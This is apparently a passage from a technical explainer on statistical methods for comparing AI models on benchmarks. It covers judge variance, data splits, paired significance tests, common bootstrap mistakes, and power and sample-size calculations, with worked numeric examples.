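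### Judges and prompts

When another AI model judges the answers, the judge and the wording of its instructions are also samples from many possible choices. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges assess responses to 141 safety prompts, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges over which particular responses were safe accounted for 44% of the total variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%.

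According to Kaplan's summary of Messing's findings, standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The shortfall depends heavily on the kind of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 91 to 93% of the time. In a simulation loosely based on AI judges rating political ideology, ordinary intervals contained the true value 42% of the time on the smallest tests and 7% on the largest.

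Coverage fell as the tests grew because a single judge graded every item. If that judge is harsher than most, the score is too low by the same amount on a test of any size, while the interval around it shrinks as the test grows. Adding two more judges and two more wordings, and allowing for them in the calculation, raised coverage to about 85%. In the safety test, Messing projected that three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much and increase that reduction by only 3%.

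Whether to count the judge as a source of error depends on the claim. A company that will use one judge in its product wants to know how that judge behaves, as Messing acknowledges, and can treat it as fixed. A researcher who reports that a model is "94% safe" usually means something that another competent judge would confirm.

### Benchmarks built from several datasets

The same choice arises when a benchmark combines several datasets, which can be treated as fixed or random. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 60% on three datasets of 1,000 items each, and its developer reports the average, 76.7%.

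Resampling items within each dataset gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which applies to claims about new items of these three kinds. Resampling whole datasets, with their items kept together, gives 7.2 points, or 8.8 after the usual correction for small samples. The standard error from resampling datasets applies to claims about the average on new datasets like these three, provided the three are a fair sample of such datasets. Three is a very small sample, and one resample in nine would contain the same dataset three times.

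Most recent work on AI agents treats the parts of a test set as fixed. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) resamples tasks within three benchmarks and gives each benchmark a constant weight. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune other models' settings, keeps the number of tasks in each research category constant. It notes that for agents that ran only once, the intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between runs.

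D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, hold the top level of their benchmark fixed. The benchmark, DigiWorld, tests agents on 15 simulated phone apps. The researchers picked the apps deliberately, so they do not treat them as a random sample. They average the success rate within each app, then average the 15 results. Their bootstrap resamples only the task templates, starting configurations and repeated attempts within each app. They report that treating all the tasks as independent trials leads to under-coverage rates above 50% on realistic benchmark structures. Their intervals apply only to these 15 apps and do not estimate how an agent would do on others.

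*BountyBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on security flaws in real software, resamples both the software projects and the flaws within them. It interprets the resulting interval as the range of success rates to expect on a new benchmark drawn from the same distribution of projects and flaws. This broader claim depends on the chosen projects being typical. Resampling at both levels also counts some variation twice, so the intervals are, if anything, slightly too wide.

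### Standard splits and random splits

All these methods assume that the test units are a random sample from the population of interest. Language processing researchers debated that assumption between 2019 and 2021. People in the field usually divided one annotated collection of text into training, validation and test portions, and everyone used the same division, called the standard split.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that years of competition on one split had produced rankings that held only on that split. They chose nine programs, published between 2000 and 2018, that label each word in an English text with its part of speech. Six still ran. They reproduced the published ranking on the standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and every difference was statistically significant. They then retrained and retested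 the six programs on 20 random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and tightened the significance threshold to account for the 20 tests.

Most of the ranking stayed the same, with one clear exception. The Stanford tagger had beaten another tagger, LAPOS, by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and scored lower on two. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20. Gorman and Bedrick recommended adding random splits to the usual evaluation. Their significance test treated words as independent, although they are grouped into sentences and articles, so it probably made small differences look more reliable than they were.

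Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits, which Gorman and Bedrick attributed to shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test portion. Random shuffling would tend to put sentences from that article in both portions, so a program would be tested on a word it had learned in training. Breaking up clusters this way makes the test easier than labelling a new article.

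Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make this problem worse. They ran seven language tasks with several kinds of split and compared the results with performance on new text that a user would expect the model to handle. For the word-labelling task, the new text was news from the Xinhua agency instead of the *Wall Street Journal*. For others, it was later tweets or headlines. Because the new texts varied in difficulty, the researchers usually measured how much of a simple baseline's error each model removed.

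Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model removed 81% of the baseline's error on random splits but 45% on new books. Søgaard and colleagues also tried deliberately hard splits. Testing on only the longest sentences still overestimated performance on five tasks, and adversarial splits, which made the test sentences as unlike the training sentences as possible, did so on four. The adversarial splits came closest to the new samples overall, with a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.030 for random splits.

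The choice of test data also changed rankings. Removing one component from their word-labelling program lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on the Xinhua articles from 0.927 to 0.930. A researcher relying on random splits would have kept a component that made the program slightly worse on the new text. Søgaard and colleagues recommended testing on several independently collected test sets, or on biased splits where those are unavailable.

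The two studies address different populations. Repeated random splits show whether a ranking depends on one particular division of a collection, but not whether it holds for text from elsewhere. The results of these splits also include variation from retraining. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the earlier work to repeated splits of two collections, on the condition that the collections represent a wider population. Søgaard and colleagues considered that condition unrealistic. Their own argument depends on treating Xinhua articles as the same kind of text as the *Wall Street Journal*. As some evidence for this, they reported that a simple classifier could distinguish two sections of the original collection with 64% accuracy, and one of those sections from the Xinhua articles with 69%.

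A further difficulty is that current models' training data may include the test itself. D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case with a script that replayed a frontier model's recorded successful actions without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use in which each task always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, which varies the starting state, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A bootstrap interval around the script's 71.1% would be no wider than one around the same score achieved without memorized answers.

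NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that hides its test data from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This prevents developers from training on the test data but does not make the items a random sample, because the items still depend on what researchers and other experts choose to contribute.

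## Testing the difference between two models

Model A leads model B by 3 points on the same 1,000 items. One way to check whether the lead is luck is to bootstrap each model's score and compare the two distributions. A's 95% interval runs from 83.3% to 87.7% and B's from 80.1% to 84.9%. The intervals overlap, which seems to suggest that the models could be equally good.

The two distributions leave out which items each model got right. Quite different patterns of answers can produce the same pair of scores:

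| Pattern of answers | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is right only where A is right | 30 | 0 | 0.54 points | below 0.0001 |
| The actual results | 65 | 35 | 1.00 points | 0.003 |
| A and B never fail on the same item | 175 | 145 | 1.79 points | 0.09 |

A scores 85.5% and B scores 82.5% in every row, so each model's bootstrap distribution is also the same in every row. Yet the evidence that A is better ranges from overwhelming to weak. A sound comparison therefore requires the distribution of the paired difference.

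### The variance of a difference

Let a and b be the two models' scores on a randomly drawn item, and let μ_a and μ_b be their expected performance. The difference a − b deviates from its own average by (a − μ_a) − (b − μ_b). Squaring this expression and averaging over the population of items gives

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

Cov(a, b) is the covariance, the average of (a − μ_a)(b − μ_b). It is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals the share of items that both models get right minus the product of their accuracies. A and B are both right on 79.0% of items. If their successes were unrelated, that share would be about 0.855 × 0.825, or 70.5%. The covariance is therefore about 0.0846, and the variance of the paired difference is

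0.12398 + 0.14438 − 2 × 0.08463 = 0.0991.

Counting the differences directly gives the same answer. The paired difference is +1 or −1 on 100 items and 0 on the rest, so its average square is 0.1. Subtracting the square of its mean, 0.03², leaves a variance of 0.0991. The standard error of the gap is √(0.0991/1,000), or 1.00 points.

An unpaired test leaves out the covariance, as if A and B had answered two separate sets of 1,000 items. The standard error is then √(1.11² + 1.20²), or 1.64 points.

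| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 1.64 points | 1.00 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.2 to 6.2 points | 1.05 to 4.95 points |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.003 |

With separate test sets, each model would have to answer about 2,700 items to measure the gap as precisely as the 1,000 shared items do.

Miller gives a version of the formula for readers who have only summary figures. If SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' item scores, the paired standard error is

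√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

For A and B, the correlation r is 0.63. Miller recommends that developers publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models, because readers can't calculate r from the two scores alone.

Correlations of about a half seem to be common. If two models have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a factor of 1/(1 − r). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one. This fits Wang's rule of thumb that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. For the gap between A and B, the rule gives a standard error of 1.11 points, slightly above the true 1.00.

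Wang also shows that a bootstrap that ignores the pairing can make a consistent difference look meaningless. Wang compared two training runs, A and B, on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software-repair tasks. Both runs started from the same saved model, and B scored higher than A throughout training. But when Wang resampled the tasks separately for each run, A came out ahead in many of the resamples. When Wang resampled the same tasks for both runs, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints as well reduced the noise from random variation in the answers and raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

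Unpaired tests are appropriate when the two models answered different random items. They are also the only option when the developers published only scores and standard errors. When the models answered the same items and their results are positively correlated, unpaired tests are too conservative. Yeh (2000) found in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* that many tests language researchers then commonly used to compare precision, recall and F1 often missed real differences because they wrongly assumed independent results.

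### Five paired tests

Several tests use the paired results. They differ in their null hypotheses, although they nearly agree on A and B:

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | An item that only one model gets right is equally likely to favour either | 0.0027 (exact version 0.0035) |
| Paired permutation test | The two models' results on any item are interchangeable | 0.0035 |
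| Paired t-test | The average paired difference over the population is zero | 0.0027 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The paired differences are symmetrical around zero | 0.0027 |
| Paired bootstrap, recentred | The two models have the same expected performance | 0.003 |

All five concern two fixed trained models, not the procedures that produced them.

McNemar's test applies to items scored right or wrong. It ignores the 900 items on which A and B had the same result, because they don't affect the difference in accuracy. The statistic is (65 − 35)² / (65 + 35), or 9.0. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a probability of 0.0027 for values of 9.0 or more. The exact version uses the binomial distribution instead to calculate the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split 65 to 35 or more unevenly.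 The null hypothesis is equivalent to equal accuracy, because each model's accuracy is the share of items both get right plus the share that it alone gets right.

The paired permutation test, also called a randomisation test, works with any metric:

1. Compute the difference between the two models' scores on the test set.
2. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, swap A's stored result with B's.
3. Recompute both scores and their difference.
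4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (R times), and count the differences at least as far from zero as the original one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1)/(R + 1).

If the models were interchangeable, it would not matter which model produced which result, so the swapped datasets show how large a gap chance alone produces. Adding 1 counts the original arrangement as one of the swaps and prevents a p-value of zero. A test set of 1,000 items has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so in practice the program samples them at random. For A and B, a swap changes the gap only on the 100 items where exactly one model was right, so a permutation test over all arrangements is the same as the exact McNemar test. The permutation test is more useful for metrics such as F1 and BLEU, where the program swaps whole stored outputs and recomputes the metric.

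A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, calculated with n − 1 instead of n. For A and B this gives 3.01, which is compared with a t distribution with 999 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable here because the average combines 100 non-zero differences.

The Wilcoxon test discards items with no difference and ranks the rest by absolute difference. It then sums the ranks of the items that favour A and compares the result with the total expected if the differences were symmetric around zero. Every non-zero difference between A and B has a size of 1, so all the ranks are tied and the test reduces to McNemar's.

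With graded scores, the Wilcoxon test can favour the model with the lower average. Suppose that one translation program scores 0.1 higher than another on 80 sentences and 0.5 lower on 20. Its average score is 0.02 lower, but the Wilcoxon test favours it, with a p-value of about 0.009. The test ranks the differences by size, so it takes into account that the 20 large differences are larger than the 80 small ones, but not that they are five times as large. Anyone who reports average scores should therefore test the difference between the averages.

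The paired bootstrap differs from the single-model bootstrap only in scoring both models on each resample:

1. Store both models' results on every item.
2. Draw 1,000 items with replacement, and use the same drawn items for both models.
3. Compute A's score minus B's score on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and read off the standard error and interval of the gap as for a single score.
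5. For a p-value, subtract the original gap of 3 points from every resampled difference. The p-value is the share of these shifted differences that are at least 3 points from zero in either direction.

Step 5, called recentring, shifts the resampled differences so that they centre on zero instead of 3 points, because a p-value is calculated assuming the true gap is zero. Without the shift, about half of the resampled differences would be 3 points or more, and the p-value would be near 0.5 for any pair of models.

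*An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) proposed a one-sided version that includes the shift. It counts the resamples in which A's lead is more than twice the observed lead, here more than 6 points. This happens in roughly 0.1% of resamples.

Other researchers skip the recentring and count the resamples in which the lead disappears. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds the share of resampled differences at or below zero and the share at or above zero, then doubles the smaller one. It calls the result a tail probability and states that this is not a null-centred test. With 5,000 resamples, the result can only change in steps of 0.0004, so the paper reports the smallest values as "p < 0.001" and never as zero. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification*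 (2026) makes a similar calculation and avoids zero by adding 1 to both the count and the number of resamples.

The one-sided recentred test counts bootstrap resamples in which the lead at least doubles, while the uncentred tail probability counts those in which it disappears or reverses. These are opposite tails of the bootstrap distribution, so the two shares are equal if the distribution is symmetrical. For A and B, both methods give a two-sided p-value of about 0.003, but they can differ widely on a small or skewed test set.

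A one-sided p-value is also valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) ranks models by their average search quality, then uses the share of resamples in which the lower-ranked model wins as the p-value. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) applies the Berg-Kirkpatrick test to pairs in which one method has already outperformed the other. In both cases the direction came from the scores, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce false positives in about 10% of comparisons between equally good models. Doubling the p-value corrects this.

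### The bootstrap against the permutation test

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, compared the recentred bootstrap with the permutation test on machine translation. They built six versions of a translation program that produced slightly different output but were essentially equivalent, so any significant difference between them would arguably be a false positive. They tested the first version against each of the others, using a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences.

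The bootstrap p-values were lower in every comparison, and Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap was more likely to produce false positives. Later papers often cited this result.

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found a flaw in the published bootstrap procedure. It took the absolute value of each resampled difference before subtracting the average. Suppose the observed gap is 3 points. A resampled difference of 6.5 gives 6.5 − 3, or 3.5, which counts as more extreme than the observed gap. A difference of −0.5 is equally far from the centre on the other side, but it gives 0.5 − 3, or −2.5, which does not count. The procedure therefore covered only one tail, while the permutation test covered both. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the two comparable:

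| Versions compared | Permutation p-value | Bootstrap p-value as published | Bootstrap p-value doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

After the correction, the bootstrap gives the higher p-value in two of the five comparisons, and the original evidence against it disappears.

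In a larger experiment, Graham and colleagues collected more than 140,000 human ratings of translations from a 2012 competition and used them to decide which programs were really better. They ran the recentred bootstrap, the uncentred bootstrap and the permutation test on each of 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English programs and 55 pairs of English-to-Spanish programs, using four automatic metrics.

At a threshold of 0.05, the three tests reached the same number of correct conclusions with every metric. With BLEU, each agreed with the human verdict on 53 of the 66 Spanish-to-English pairs and 34 of the 55 English-to-Spanish pairs. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the tests never differed by more than two conclusions. The metrics were a much bigger source of error than the tests. For English-to-Spanish, the results did not show that any combination of test and metric did better than chance.

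These test sets were large, and the permutation test has a theoretical advantage on small ones because it does not assume that the test set resembles the wider population. Riezler and Maxwell note that the bootstrap does make this assumption, which lets it support conclusions about the population, such as an interval for the size of the gap. The permutation test on its own gives only a p-value.

### Choosing a test

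Dror and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing a significance test. If the test statistic comes from a known distribution, such as the normal, they recommend a parametric test such as the t-test. Otherwise, they recommend the bootstrap or the permutation test for small data, and tests that need no resampling, such as McNemar's or Wilcoxon's, for large data.

The second step conflicts with the rest of their paper, where Dror and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less effective on small test sets. They also surveyed papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. Of 180 experimental papers, 63 reported a significance test and 42 of those named it. Dror and colleagues judged that six of the 42 had used the wrong test, and one of their three grounds was using a bootstrap on a small test set. A researcher who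 followed the tree could therefore be judged to have used the wrong test.

The tree seems to use "small" to mean small enough to resample in a reasonable time, because Dror and colleagues give computing time as the reason for avoiding resampling on large datasets. Computing time rarely matters, because resampling reuses the stored scores, so a large test set is seldom a reason to avoid it. A small test set, however, is a reason to avoid the bootstrap.

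Suppose that two models answer 20 items, that A alone is right on five, and that they have the same result on the other 15. The tests now disagree:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Uncentred bootstrap tail probability, doubled | 0.006 |
| Recentred bootstrap | 0.017 |
| Paired t-test | 0.021 |
| McNemar's test, chi-squared version | 0.025 |
| McNemar's test, exact version | 0.063 |

Only the exact test finds the result not significant at 0.05. Its p-value is the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, which is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. The bootstrap is too confident because the sample has no items on which only B is right, so no resample can have one either. However, with five disagreements the exact test's p-value can never be lower than 0.0625, so the test cannot detect even a large real difference at the 0.05 level.

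The choice of test should depend first on the metric, then on the number of items on which the models differ. The exact McNemar test suits items marked right or wrong, works on a test set of any size, and takes almost no computing. A paired t-test is enough for the average of graded scores over hundreds of items. F1, BLEU and similar metrics need a permutation test for the p-value and, if the test set is reasonably large, a paired bootstrap for the confidence interval. When items come in clusters, the permutation test should swap whole clusters and the bootstrap should resample whole clusters.

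Dror and colleagues would also object to a t-test on right-or-wrong items, which is another of their three grounds for counting a test as wrong. The objection matters on the 20-item test, where the t-test's p-value is a third of the exact one, but it matters little for A and B, where the t-test gives 0.0027 and the exact test gives 0.0035.

On a large test set, the choice of statistical test matters mainly for results near the significance threshold. Kotawala compares two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 items, where their scores differed by 0.46 points. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, the exact version gave 0.054, and the 95% interval from a paired bootstrap included zero. The evidence is nearly the same in all three, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on the choice of test.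 Researchers who choose the test in advance are less tempted to pick one because it gives a significant result.

### Judging by whether intervals overlap

If the separate 95% intervals of two models don't overlap, the difference between them is significant at 0.05. The difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap, as it is for A and B. The usual intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 4.5 points for A and B, while a gap of 3.2 points is enough for significance in an unpaired test and 1.95 in a paired test. For these models, requiring the intervals to separate is equivalent to using a p-value threshold of about 0.000005 in the paired test instead of 0.05.

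Published reports often give only a separate interval for each model's score. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models did this for HumanEval, the coding test with 164 problems, and Wang notes that the intervals extended about 7 points either side of the score. Two such intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 14 points. Combining the intervals correctly in an unpaired test reduces the required gap to about 10 points, and Wang observes that many of the comparisons in the report fall short of even that. With the item-level results, a paired test would typically require a gap of about 8 points.

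A related shortcut, checking whether B's score falls inside A's interval, ignores the sampling error in B's score. B's 82.5% is outside A's interval of 83.3% to 87.7%, so the shortcut happens to give the right answer here. But for two equally good models with similar scores on separate test sets, it would report a difference about 17% of the time. On shared items, it works only when the correlation between the models is about 0.5 or higher, which a reader can't check from the scores alone.

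### Running a t-test on bootstrap scores

Some researchers bootstrap each model's score and then run a t-test on the two sets of resampled scores, as if each resample were a new observation. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend this procedure with either a t-test or a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values from one group tend to exceed values from the other.

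A t-test on two models' bootstrap scores is flawed because the analyst chooses the number of resamples. Suppose one model gets 840 of 1,000 items right and another gets 839. Each collection of resampled scores has a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, and the averages differ by 0.1 points. The t-test divides this gap by the standard error of the difference between the averages, which is √(1.16² + 1.16²)/√B, where B is the number of resamples. With 1,000 resamples, t is about 1.9, just short of significance. With 10,000, it is about 6.1, which gives a p-value of about one in a billion. A Mann-Whitney test gives nearly the same results. Yet if 51 items were answered correctly by only the first model and 50 by only the second, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 1.

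The t-test on resampled scores checks whether the averages of the two bootstrap distributions differ. No test is needed to answer this, because each average is almost exactly the model's observed score, and the observed scores are known to differ. Taking more resamples makes the averages more precise but adds no information about how the models would perform on other test items.

*Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026) draws 5,000 bootstrap averages for each condition and compares conditions with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. With 5,000 resamples, a gap only needs to be 3% of its true standard error to count as significant. The paper reports every p-value below 0.001 as "p < 10⁻³", explaining that extremely small values, such as 10⁻⁴⁰, can be unreliable. P-values that small are a common symptom of treating bootstrap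 averages as independent observations.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes an error-bar calculation with a related mistake. It divides the standard deviation of the resampled scores by the square root of the sample size, but that standard deviation is already the standard error. If done as described, this would shrink A's standard error from 1.11 points to 0.04. The study's significance tests correctly resample the paired differences.

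A bootstrap can supply the standard error for a sound test if the program computes the difference between the two models on each resample. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to compare models of brain activity, estimating the variance of the performance difference for each pair. For A and B, the observed gap of 3 points divided by the bootstrap standard error of 1.00 is 3.0. Raising the number of resamples from 1,000 to 10,000 makes this ratio more stable but does not tend to increase it.

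### Reading the share of resamples won as a probability

A paired bootstrap also shows how often each model wins. A scores higher than B in about 99.9% of resamples, but this proportion is not the probability that A is the better model. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) comes close to equating the two. It pairs its resamples correctly, but describes the proportion in which one model scores higher as the "empirical probability" that it outperformed the other.

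The proportion of resamples of a single test set in which model A beats model B is roughly 1 minus a one-sided p-value. Reading it as the probability that A is better is therefore a common misreading of p-values. When the two models are equally good and the test set is large, the proportion is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so one of the models will win at least 95% of the resamples in about 10% of such comparisons.

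If the test set is large and the prior treats all possible gaps as equally plausible, the probability that A is better is close to the share of resamples that A wins. That prior poorly suits a developer who tests many small changes, most of which do almost nothing. A more realistic prior would lower the probability.

Even with the flat prior, the chance that A would beat B again on 1,000 new items is about 98%, not 99.9%, because the new test would add its own sampling error to the uncertainty left by the first. The share of resamples that A wins also doesn't show how large its lead is. A model with a true advantage of 0.1 points would win nearly every resample of a large enough test set.

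The share of resamples a model wins is a sound basis for a significance threshold. Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, compared models that predict when hospital patients are stable enough to move from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They drew 1,000 resamples, using the same cases for every model, and recorded how often the best model beat each of the others. For a single comparison, they treat a difference as significant if the best model wins more than 97.5% of the resamples, and they raised this cut-off to allow for several comparisons. Apart from ties, the 97.5% rule is equivalent to checking whether the 95% percentile interval for the paired difference lies entirely above zero.

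## How small a difference a test set can detect

The 3-point gap between models A and B is significant on 1,000 items. A real gap of 1 point would usually go undetected on the same test, because the standard error of the gap is itself about 1 point. A test's power to detect a real gap depends on the size of the gap, the number of items and how often the two models disagree. If two models disagree on 10% of items, as A and B do, a paired test on 1,000 items with a threshold of 0.05 has roughly this power:

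| True gap | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% |
| 2 points | 52% |
| 3 points | 85% |
| 4 points | 98% |

The smallest detectable difference, or minimum detectable effect, is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a stated power, by convention 80%. For this test it is 2.8 points.

### How many items a comparison needs

A paired test is significant at 0.05 when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Miller writes out the standard error in full and solves for the number of items:

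n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent items.
- δ is the smallest true gap that the evaluator wants to detect.
- α is the false positive rate. For a rate of 0.05, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing a gap of size δ, or 1 minus the power. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
- ω² measures how much the difference between the models' chances of success varies from item to item.
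- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's answers to the same item.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives per item.

If each model answers each item once, the middle bracket is the variance of the paired difference. For right-or-wrong items, this almost equals the disagreement rate, here 0.1. The z values give (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 870 items. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 7,850, because a gap one third the size needs nine times as many items. If the two models disagreed on only 5% of items, both numbers would halve.

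In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the answers have no randomness, so detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But the 1/9 is a mistake. Miller assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12 and about 730 questions. The recommendation is still reasonable as a round number for 3-point gaps, but far too low for 1-point gaps.

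The formula also shows when repeated answers are worth collecting. Miller considers a test of 198 questions on which each model's answers have a variance of 1/6. Increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. If items are clustered, the same formula applies with a cluster-adjusted variance. If clustering doubles the standard error, the test needs four times as many items to detect the same difference.

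An evaluator has to choose δ before seeing the test results. Putting the observed gap of 3 points into the formula afterwards gives a power of about 85% for the comparison of A and B, but this number is only the p-value in another form. Any result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would have a power of about 50%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) therefore advises against calculating power from the observed gap. It also warns against adding items until a result becomes significant, since anyone who continues for long enough will get a significant result even if the systems don't differ.

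The disagreement rate can be estimated from the validation set. Card and colleagues checked this on 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and found that both the gaps and the agreement rates on the validation set had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. For 19 submissions, the validation results predicted at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best model. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, close to the predicted share.

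### Tests that were too small

Card and colleagues applied the same reasoning to published language research. GLUE was then a popular collection of English-language tasks. They gathered 57 claims of improvement on it from 14 papers and estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that each task's test set could detect with 80% power. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
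|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements on GLUE came from comparisons with adequate power, and suggested that researchers consider retiring MRPC and SST-2 for comparing models. Studies that used human raters had even less power. Of the human-rating experiments they surveyed from a 2019 conference, 69% had 100 or fewer items. With three raters per item and typical variation between raters, an experiment with 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

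Language models have since outgrown GLUE, but small test sets remain common, including in safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a drop in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test.

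That calculation assumes the two models answered separate prompts. If they answered the same ones, and the safer model failed only where the other also failed, about 1,560 prompts would be enough. Real pairs of models would need a number between the two figures. The paper also distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate, which needs less data. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 randomly drawn prompts, its harm rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the same 520 prompts would rarely show that it is safer than a model with a rate of 1%.

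### Ranking models near the top of a test

The same problem arises when good models have nearly saturated a test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. The prompts form 136 families of four variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. The researchers ranked the models by a strict measure, the estimated chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four prompts four times. These are their five best models, with 95% intervals:

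| Model | Accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (±1.6) | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |

The accuracy gap between the top two models is half a point, or about three prompts out of 544. If each model had answered only once, a three-prompt lead could not have been significant, since the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of at least 0.25. If the two models disagreed on 2% of prompts, detecting a half-point gap with 80% power would take about 6,300 independent prompts. The published intervals allow only an unpaired test, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 even for the 2.2-point gap between first and fifth place.

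The strict measure separates the models more, but it is also noisier. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the gap between first and second place and about 0.0025 for the gap between first and fifth.

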